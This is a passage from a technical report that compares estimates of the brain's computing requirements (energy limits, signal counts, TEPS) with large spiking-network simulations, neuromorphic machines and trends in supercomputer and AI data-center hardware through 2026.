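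In 2016 Sandberg also started from 20 watts and got 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, more than twice as many. The difference comes from his figure for the energy per bit, 1.3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The formula gives that figure if one uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693), so he most likely used the wrong logarithm.

### From erasures to FLOP/s

An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. When it adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit result, it loses at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could therefore do at most about 10<sup>21</sup> such operations per second. Existing digital multiplier designs also erase bits at intermediate steps, at least 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10<sup>19</sup>.

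The brain doesn't have to work like this, however. In theory, a machine can carry out any computation with almost no erasures by keeping enough information to run each step backward. Some hard problems don't require any erasures. Factoring a very large number, for example, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic but loses no information, since multiplying the factors gives back the original number. Turning the limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation.

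The physicist Jess Riedel gave Carlsmith a reason to expect the brain to erase a lot of information. When a rock flies toward someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eyes, and the brain must reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, discarding almost all the information. Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way for a brain to compute. If evolution had produced useful operations that erase nothing, brains might have relied on them from the start.

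The brain's actual energy use is better evidence. A spike in the cortex carries roughly one bit and uses more than 10<sup>10</sup> kT of energy. The brain's parts are also large, warm and noisy, and many of its signals travel by diffusion, which increases entropy. Computing close to Landauer's limit would require extremely delicate machinery, and engineers are far from achieving this. The V100 chip, for example, uses about a billion times the minimum energy for each FLOP.

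Cells get most of their energy from a molecule called ATP, which releases about 25 kT when it breaks down. The brain's 20 watts is enough for about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> of these molecules per second. If every useful operation uses at least one molecule, matching the brain's work needs no more than about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that each operation uses at least ten, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s.

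Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, doesn't accept this. He thinks some processes in the brain may waste almost no energy and still contribute to its computation. Biology can be efficient, since cells assembling proteins use only about ten times the Landauer minimum for each step. Carlsmith still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, though he says the most persuasive arguments for this depend on how much energy the brain's parts waste and very little on Landauer's principle.

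If he is right, a program could match the brain's performance with less than a thousandth of the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for a simulation that tracks the small molecules in every cell. An emulation might still need the full 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s.

### Signals passed along connections

The last approach measures communication. AI Impacts uses a benchmark called TEPS, for traversed edges per second. The computer is given a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges. It starts from one point and visits all the neighbors, then all of their neighbors, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The test involves little arithmetic, so the score mostly reflects how fast the machine moves data.

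To apply this to the brain, AI Impacts treats neurons as points, synapses as edges, and the arrival of a spike at a synapse as following an edge. Its count of synaptic events, 0.18 to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second, is therefore also an estimate of the brain's performance in TEPS. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

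Only the ratio of computation to communication adds anything to the count, and it reflects what buyers of supercomputers wanted. They mostly run physical simulations, which need a lot of arithmetic, and a brain may need much less arithmetic for each signal. The ratio has also changed as computers have developed.

Christiano instead compared the brain with a single chip, the V100. Allowing about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves roughly 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10<sup>9</sup> over long distances. The V100 moves ten times the first amount to and from its memory, and 300 times the second to other chips. If the chip's designers and evolution were about equally good at balancing computation against communication, the brain's computing power should be no greater than the V100's 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.

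A comparison based on memory points the other way. At one byte per synapse, the brain has the storage of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Moravec made a similar comparison in 1998 and found that it supported his retina estimate. He observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so 10<sup>14</sup> synapses at one byte each corresponded to 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. But the V100 performs about 3,000 FLOP/s for each byte it stores. The agreement between Moravec's estimates depended on a ratio that has since changed, and the ratio behind AI Impacts' conversion may change too.

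### How far the methods agree

No number lies in all the ranges in the table below, because Drexler's comparisons stop at 10<sup>13</sup> and the TEPS conversion starts at 10<sup>16</sup>. But most of the methods estimate how much computing power is enough, so a low figure doesn't contradict a high one. A computer with 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, slightly less than Fugaku had in 2020, would be enough by every estimate in the table except the upper part of the range from retinal networks. The two energy limits are much higher, but they are only upper bounds.

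The methods share some of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. Counting signals and converting TEPS both start from the number of synapses and the firing rate, so an error in either input would affect both estimates. The comparisons with vision and language programs mostly avoid those inputs, and the visual-cortex range is close to Carlsmith's range from counting signals. This match is the best independent support for the count, though different guesses for s and k could easily have changed the result by a factor of 100. The energy limits depend least on theories of how the brain works, but they allow requirements thousands of times higher than the count.

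| Method | FLOP/s | What the figure means | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting signals (Carlsmith) | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Enough, if simple models of neurons are adequate | Depends on synapse counts and firing rates |
| Retina, from robot vision (Moravec) | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | Enough, if the brain resembles the retina and edges and motion are most of the retina's work | Separate from the count, except when scaled by synapses |
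| Retina, from neural networks | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> | Enough to predict spikes, if the scaling holds; possibly far more than needed | Same scaling factors as Moravec's estimate |
| Visual cortex | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Enough, if the guesses for s and k are right | Separate from the count |
| Speech and translation (Drexler) | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> | Enough, if the guessed shares of the brain are right | Separate from the count; same method as for the visual cortex |
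| Landauer's principle | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Ceiling, if each FLOP replaces at least one erasure | Needs only the brain's power and temperature |
| One ATP molecule per operation | 10<sup>20</sup> | Ceiling, if no useful operation uses less | Same power figure as the Landauer limit |
| TEPS conversion (AI Impacts) | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Computing power of a supercomputer that communicates as fast as the brain | Same inputs as the count |
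| Comparison with a V100 (Christiano) | 10<sup>14</sup> or less | Rough guess from communication alone | Shares firing rates with the count |

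## Large brain simulations that have been run

Several teams have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, so there is direct evidence of how large a computer such a network needs. The last column of the table gives the seconds of computing needed for each simulated second, which would be 1 for a simulation that ran in real time. Point neurons, such as the integrate-and-fire model, have no dendrites. The speeds and sizes for the IBM and K computer runs come from a survey by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*. Dashes mark missing figures.

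| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Point | 27 ordinary processors | about 4 million |
| IBM cat-scale cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | Blue Gene, 147,456 processors | 643 for each spike per second of average firing |
| K computer, 2014 | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
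| K computer, 2019 | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – |
| Jülich scaling test, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point | Leonardo, 1,024 graphics chips | – |
| Jülich projection, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | JUPITER | Not a run |
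| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

### From Izhikevich to the K computer

By his own account, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain in 2005 on a cluster of 27 processors. One simulated second took 50 days, so a simulated day would have taken nearly 12,000 years. Storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, far more than he had, so his program recomputed them at every time step.

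IBM's 2009 model had roughly the scale of a cat's cortex and used some details of cat anatomy. The survey lists 8.87 trillion synapses for it in one place and 0.887 trillion in another. The larger figure is probably right, because the title of IBM's paper mentions 10<sup>13</sup> synapses. At the listed average firing rate of 19.1 spikes per second, simulating one second took more than three hours.

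In 2014, Japan's K computer took 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of neurons. Five years later, another team used the same machine to simulate a second of activity in a network with twice as many synapses. This took less than six minutes and used fewer nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). Since the hardware was the same, the gain came from better software and a model that was easier to simulate. Neurons in the later network connected mainly to others nearby, so fewer spikes had to be sent across the machine.

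### Human-scale runs

The Fudan run was the first at this scale to use measurements from an actual person, the project's leader, Jianfeng Feng. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) describes how the team turned his brain scans into a network. They divided the brain into about 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its gray matter. A scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibers gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks. The program then used these probabilities to choose at random which individual neurons to connect.

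Each neuron received an average of 1,000 inputs, or 100 in the cerebellum. These averages imply about 24 trillion synapses, half the published total of 47.8 trillion. Either the total includes each connection twice or the largest run had denser wiring.

A simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Quadrupling the activity less than doubled the running time, so a large part of the computation must be the same however few spikes there are. Extrapolating linearly from the results for 7 and 15 spikes per second gives about 55 seconds for neurons that fire once a second. The brain's firing rates are probably that low or lower, but the simulation would still have been far slower than real time at those rates.

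Multiplying synapses by firing rate and dividing by the running time gives the number of synaptic events handled per second of computing. This was about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> for IBM's run, 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> for the K computer in 2019 and 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> for the Fudan run at its lowest firing rate. The number rose more than 300-fold in 15 years, though the Fudan team made its task easier by using millisecond time steps, ten times as long as those in the other two runs. Carlsmith estimates that the brain itself handles 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events per second.

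Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Fudan run, that the simulation included roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses and used roughly a tenth of an exaflop machine. They infer that the largest supercomputers have roughly the capacity needed to model every synapse.

*CerebroSim*, a September 2026 preprint by Feng, Lyu and colleagues, supports this, at least for the lower estimates of how many synapses a human brain has. They simulated 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. As they enlarged the network and the machine together, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the main phase of the simulation kept 91 percent of its efficiency. The run took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't say how much brain activity it covered, so its speed can't be compared with Fudan's. Their synapses also never change, because they left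 out learning. They thought biologists knew too little to set its parameters across a whole brain.

### A smaller and more detailed model

The mouse cortex simulation run on Fugaku in 2025 has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as these networks, but each neuron has a realistic branching shape. The program tracks the flow of ions and the voltage in many compartments of every neuron. According to SciTechDaily, the model covers 86 connected brain regions and uses the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, called it "only the first step".

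Simulating neurons in more detail takes much more computing power. The mouse simulation had about 60 neurons on each Fugaku node, while CerebroSim had 4.7 million on each LineShine node. A LineShine node is roughly 40 times as fast, but CerebroSim still simulated more than a thousand times as many neurons for the same rated speed.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, 1,800 times as many as the mouse model. If the computation needed grows in proportion, simulating a human cortex at this level of detail would take 1,800 machines like Fugaku, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, to run at the same speed as the mouse model. Zanichelli and colleagues write that a biophysically detailed model of the whole human brain would need an exascale computer (one that performs at least 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s) to run in real time, even with optimal software. Judging by the Fugaku run, one such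 computer would be far too small with present software. Better software could make up some of the difference, since the mouse simulation used only about 2 percent of Fugaku's rated speed.

### What has happened on JUPITER

The largest simulation in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons, about 1 percent of the human cortex's 20 billion, and ran on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. Tangermann, covering this work in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reported that a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany had demonstrated that a network with all 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. The paper reports no run of that size on any machine.

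The larger figures are extrapolations from a memory test. The Italian computing center's rules limited the size of the team's runs, so they used a single node to build its share of a much larger network, as though thousands of other nodes were building the rest. They measured the memory and time this took, but didn't simulate any neurons firing. The results suggested that the network would fit on all of Leonardo, and since JUPITER has more nodes and more memory per chip, the team concluded that JUPITER could hold a network the size of the human cortex. The tests are good evidence about memory, but they don't show how fast the network would run.

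The test network was also simpler than a cortex, because each neuron received 11,250 inputs from neurons chosen at random from the whole network. Jülich researchers have built a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex from anatomical data, but EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* gives its size as 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses.

The planned network would still be an advance in one respect. Golosio and colleagues point out that their program, unlike the Fudan program, stores information about individual synapses. A simulated brain that learns needs this information because learning changes each synapse differently.

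### Brain-sized networks and brains

Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, told New Scientist that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. If so, researchers would have to run a brain-sized network to find out what it does. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told the magazine that researchers can't yet reproduce a brain, and that matching its size isn't enough to do so.

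His distinction applies to all the human-scale runs. A person's memories and skills are believed to depend on which particular neurons connect and how strongly, so a network whose connections are set at random to match regional averages contains no one's memories or skills.

The strengths of the connections are also largely guesses. The Fudan team adjusted theirs until the simulated blood-oxygen signals matched Feng's resting-state scans, reaching an average correlation of 0.93. This does little to confirm the strengths, because the team compared the model with the same signals they had used to adjust it. Each block of cortex contained more than 800,000 simulated neurons on average, but the scan gave only one signal per block, so many different networks could have matched it. The team also did the fitting on a smaller network, of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and used the results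 to choose parameters for the full one.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls the Fudan run the closest thing yet to a "true human brain model". Its most lifelike result came from a task in which one of the researchers lay in a scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team drove the model's visual input region with signals chosen to reproduce the activity in the same region of the researcher's brain, rather than with the pictures themselves, and let the activity spread. The simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.53 across the brain. The team then used a statistical formula, trained on the researcher's scans and ratings, to predict ratings from the model's activity. These predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings.

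This is some evidence that the large-scale wiring carries activity to roughly the right regions. But the model began with a recording of the person's response to each picture, and the formula produced the ratings. Nobody has got one of these networks to hold a conversation or solve a problem. That isn't evidence against simple neuron models, since even a network of perfect neuron models would fail if its wiring were random.

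The runs therefore support the narrow claim that existing computers can hold and run a network of 86 billion simple neurons with unchanging synapses.

### Why memory and communication run out first

In a simple model, each spike that reaches a synapse requires only one addition. But the processor first has to fetch the synapse's record from memory and find the receiving neuron, which may be stored almost anywhere.

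Each LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion 64-bit operations per second but read only about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory. If a synapse takes up 8 bytes, as Sandberg and Bostrom allowed, the node could do about 120 operations in the time it takes to read one synapse. A program that needs only one or two operations per synapse leaves the arithmetic circuits idle about 99 percent of the time. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, about 1 percent of its nodes' peak.

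Arithmetic speed doesn't seem to have been the limit for the Fudan machine either. If its capacity was 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, it could have performed about 20,000 operations for every synaptic event it handled, and a simple model needs only a few. That capacity is at the top of Carlsmith's range for matching the brain, yet the machine ran one of the simplest models 65 times slower than real time. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth, which is hard to achieve.

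Spikes also have to travel between nodes. Feng and colleagues found that the average message in their simulation was 357 bytes long, but the links in a supercomputer reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Their software therefore bundles messages that are going the same way. It also uses the time that real spikes take to travel. If a spike is due to arrive several steps later, the network can deliver it while the processors do other work. These changes made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

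This can hide only some of the time spent waiting for messages. When the team simulated half a brain on all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71 percent because each node had so little computing to do that it finished before its messages arrived. Eventually, adding more nodes no longer speeds up a network of fixed size.

A computer can also have too little memory to hold the network. At 8 bytes each, 10<sup>15</sup> synapses fill 8,000 terabytes, and El Capitan, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, has about 5,400. Older software made this worse because each processor kept an entry for every neuron in the network, including neurons with no connection to anything it stored. R&D World's *Researchers Find Algorithm for Large-Scale Brain Simulations* (2018) reported that supercomputers of the time could represent about 1 percent of the brain's neurons, and that with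 the old software even machines 10 to 100 times as fast would have represented only slightly more.

CerebroSim drops the useless entries and can also run without storing synapses. Like Izhikevich's program, it can regenerate a neuron's connections whenever the neuron fires, using the same random seed so that they always come out the same. In a test on a small part of the model, the two measures together reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original. But regeneration works only because the connections are random and never change. A seed can't reproduce the wiring of a real brain or the effects of learning, so a simulation that included either would need memory to store its synapses.

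Computers' arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed at which they move data. Amir Gholami and colleagues calculated in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) that, over twenty years, the peak speed of server processors grew by a factor of 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6, and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. In total, processor speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 110-fold, and link bandwidth 30-fold.

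The table compares El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest computer of 2002, using their published specifications.

| | Earth Simulator, 2002 | El Capitan, 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 64-bit FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 68,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | about 1,400 times |
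| Memory, terabytes | 10 | 5,400 | about 540 times |
| Bandwidth between nodes, bytes per second | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 140 times |

The Earth Simulator could read four bytes from memory per operation, while El Capitan can read less than a tenth of a byte. The decline is smaller than Gholami's rates imply, probably because El Capitan has unusually fast memory stacked beside its processors. Extrapolating from FLOP/s alone would still have overestimated the growth in memory by a factor of more than 100.

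### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips are one response to this problem. They have many small circuits, each with its own memory, instead of a fast processor that fetches data from a large separate memory. The data for each synapse is therefore stored next to the circuit that uses it. The circuits do most of their work only when spikes arrive, which saves energy. Examples include IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi, and SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, which came out of European research.

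Intel announced one of the largest such machines, Hala Point, in 2024, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven and draws at most 2,600 watts. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel says the machine can run a network of that many neurons 20 times faster than real time, which no ordinary supercomputer in the table above came close to doing.

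The main limit is capacity. Hala Point has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has 1,000 or more. Holding 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take about 780 such machines, with 900,000 chips in total. They would draw 2 megawatts, which is quite feasible, but 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would take ten times as many machines.

Connecting all those chips would bring back part of the original problem. By Intel's figures, Hala Point's chips can move a combined 16,000 terabytes per second to and from their own memory, but only 5 terabytes per second to one another. The design works best when most spikes stay on the chip where they started. The Fudan team doubts that neuromorphic machines are ready to simulate a human brain, partly because the machines are too small and partly because the brain's long-range connections are unevenly distributed.

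IBM's program Compass simulated a human-scale network of TrueNorth circuits, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, on a conventional supercomputer. The simulation ran 388 times slower than real time.

Extra biological detail could change which hardware is best. Wang and Aimone of Sandia expect that adding dendrites and learning may eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses. Graphics chips are most efficient when they do the same thing to many items at once, but a realistic brain model has many kinds of neurons doing different things. They therefore suggest neuromorphic hardware may suit such models better. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend stress-testing the largest existing neuromorphic machines to find out where they fail.

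## How fast computing hardware has grown

The forecasters of the 1990s expected computers to match the brain roughly on schedule, because computing hardware had been improving at a fairly steady rate for decades, a trend they usually called Moore's law. In 1998 Bostrom defined the law as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, but explained in a note that this was not what Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had said. In 1965 Moore observed that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. For a long time, density, speed, price, energy use and the size of the largest machine improved at similar enough rates that the distinction hardly mattered, but their rates have since diverged.

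### Density and speed

According to Nvidia's published specifications, its V100 chip of 2017 has 21 billion transistors, and its H100 of 2022, which is almost exactly the same size, has 80 billion. Transistor density therefore grew by about 30% a year, doubling about every 2.6 years.

Speed grew faster than transistor count. The V100 performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and the H100 about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the H100 is eight times as fast with less than four times the transistors. The H100 devotes more of its circuitry to the multiplications that neural networks need, and it also uses more than twice the power.

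*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studies the machines that companies and governments use to train AI. It cites figures showing that the speed of AI chips in general grew by a factor of 1.38 a year at 16 bits and 1.28 a year at 32 bits. In the leading AI supercomputers, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2025, probably because their owners buy the best chips available.

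### Operations per dollar

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of what computing costs. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found that computer power per dollar grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling about every 19 months. In a 2002 version of the paper, he put growth since 1900 at 30 to 35 percent a year. The longer average is lower because computing improved slowly before World War II, perhaps tenfold in a century. Moravec's figures show a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 alone. The two histories therefore differ widely on how fast mechanical calculators improved, but both show a sharp acceleration when electronic computers arrived.

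The total improvement in computing performance is uncertain. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by Nordhaus, estimated it at between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. At 55 percent growth a year, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take almost nine years.

The fastest sustained fall in prices came later. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Nordhaus's data imply a tenfold improvement every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. Prices listed by the website HumanProgress suggest that about the same rate continued, with a gigaflop (10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s) costing $640 in 2000 and $0.03 in late 2017. But such prices depend heavily on the choice of hardware and precision. Grace (2015) estimated about $3 per gigaflop, a hundred times the price that HumanProgress gives for two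 years later.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but had been falling more slowly since the mid-2010s. The figures for AI supercomputers are consistent with this. Their speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and their cost by a factor of 1.9, so each year a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before.

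### Operations per joule

Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little energy. For ordinary supercomputers, they cite 4.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> 64-bit operations per joule for the most efficient machine of 2013 and 6.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> for that of 2023, which works out to a factor of 1.31 a year.

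In early 2025, xAI's Colossus supercomputer performed about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> 16-bit operations per joule. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the brain, which runs on 20 watts, performs the equivalent of 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per joule, about 75 times as many. If the energy efficiency of computers grows by 34% a year, they would take about 15 years to close that gap.

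### The largest machines

TOP500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations at 64-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.45 times a year for the top machine between 1994 and 2023, which seems too slow for the period as a whole. The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Growth of 1.45 times a year would have raised that to about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> by 2026, but the current leader, LineShine, is more than 30 times as fast as that.

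The speed of the top-ranked supercomputer doubled every 14 months on average from 1997 to 2016, when China's Sunway TaihuLight took first place with 9.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Growth then slowed to one doubling every 2.2 years, reaching 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s when LineShine took first place in 2026. Part of this slowdown may reflect machines missing from the list rather than slower progress in hardware. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) points out that China stopped submitting new machines after 2016 and resumed only in June 2026, with LineShine.

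AI supercomputers have grown much faster, doubling in speed every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Measured in doublings, about half of that growth came from faster chips and half from using more of them. Speed rose by a factor of 2.5 a year, or about 240-fold over six years. Spending rose by a factor of 1.9 a year, or about 47-fold, so cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of five. Power use doubled every year or so. Most of the growth therefore came from companies buying more chips and electricity, and better technology alone would have produced a much slower trend.

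Comparing the leading machine of 2019 with that of 2025 makes the role of money even clearer.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 57 times |
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7 times |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 8 times |
| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 35 times |
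| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23 times |

(A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, but its chips add up to a tenth of that.) By this comparison, a dollar bought only 1.6 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2019. This understates the typical improvement, because Summit was far above the trend for its time and governments often get discounts that companies don't. Colossus's cost is also an estimate, and Pilz and colleagues expect such estimates to be within a factor of three of the truth 90 percent of the time. Their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the rate of 2.5 times a year is less certain than its statistical margin (2.4 to 2.7) suggests.

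The research organization Epoch AI finds even faster growth since then. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This trend covers only a short period, and the figure includes all the computing capacity at a site, even chips that may be working on unrelated jobs.

| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
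| Transistor density, V100 to H100 | 1.3 times | 2.6 years | 2017–2022 |
| Speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6 times | 18 months | 2019–2025 |
| Operations per dollar, all computing | 1.55 times | 19 months | 1940–2001 |
| Operations per dollar, AI supercomputers | 1.3 times | 2.5 years | 2019–2025 |
| Operations per joule, AI supercomputers | 1.34 times | 2.4 years | 2019–2025 |
| Largest machine on the TOP500 list | 1.8 times | 14 months | 1997–2016 |
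| Largest machine on the TOP500 list | 1.4 times | 2.2 years | 2016–2026 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Largest AI data center | 3.3 times | 7 months | 2024–2026 |

Extrapolating the last row to 2100 gives an absurd result, while extrapolating the first gives slow growth. How long any of these trends can last is a separate question.

### Where hardware stands at the end of 2026

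TOP500 (2026) ranks LineShine first in November, at 2.198 exaflops. Four other machines reach an exaflop at 64-bit precision: El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States, and JUPITER in Germany. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the 500 machines together perform 19.57 exaflops, only 4.4 percent more than six months earlier. Just 27 are new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of chips and memory, because AI data center builders are buying so much of the supply.

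Epoch AI measures those data centers in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak speed of one H100 chip. It lists Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, as the largest in the world, at about 1.1 million units. At 16-bit precision, this is about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ahead of Colossus 2 on power for computing hardware, with 1,037 megawatts compared with 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

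Comparing these speeds with LineShine's requires converting between precisions, and the conversion factor differs from machine to machine. El Capitan performs 1.8 exaflops (1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s) on TOP500's 64-bit test, but Pilz and colleagues put its 16-bit speed at 22 percent of Colossus's, or 44 exaflops, which is 24 times as much. Lux, a new American machine described in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), performs 0.317 exaflops at 64 bits, 20 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits, so its speed rises more than 120-fold from 64 bits to 4. LineShine gains far less because it has no special circuits for low-precision numbers. In a test that allows lower precision, TOP500 recorded 7.92 exaflops for it, only 3.6 times its 64-bit speed.

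Dividing Colossus 2's 16-bit speed by El Capitan's ratio of 24 gives a 64-bit speed of about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, still 20 times LineShine's. But chips designed for AI may have very little 64-bit circuitry, so the true speed could be much lower.

The next table compares these machines with three estimates of the computing power needed. Carlsmith estimates that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's performance, and that 10<sup>21</sup> is very probably enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating every neuron and spike would take 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

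| Machine and precision | FLOP/s | Compared with 10<sup>15</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>18</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>21</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip, 16-bit | 10<sup>15</sup> | equal | 0.001 times | a millionth |
| LineShine, 64-bit | 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2,200 times | 2.2 times | 0.002 times |
| LineShine, mixed | 7.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 7,900 times | 7.9 times | 0.008 times |
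| El Capitan, 16-bit | 4.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 44,000 times | 44 times | 0.04 times |
| Colossus 2, 16-bit | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.1 million times | 1,100 times | 1.1 times |

Carlsmith's estimates allow for low-precision arithmetic, so one H100 chip already meets his lower figure and one data center meets his higher one. At Colossus's prices, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s costs about $35,000, 10<sup>18</sup> costs $35 million and 10<sup>21</sup> costs $35 billion.

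Most of these are peak speeds, which a brain model is unlikely to reach because it has to move so much data. For example, on a second TOP500 test, which depends mainly on memory and communication, LineShine runs at 0.022 exaflops, 1 percent of its speed on the first.

### How the old forecasts turned out

Bostrom gave date ranges for when the largest machines would reach 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and both were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005. TaihuLight fell just short of the higher one in 2016, and Summit passed it in 2018, even at 64-bit precision. Until 2016, speed doubled about as fast as he had assumed. He also warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, which was sensible, given how much the growth of the largest machines has slowed since.

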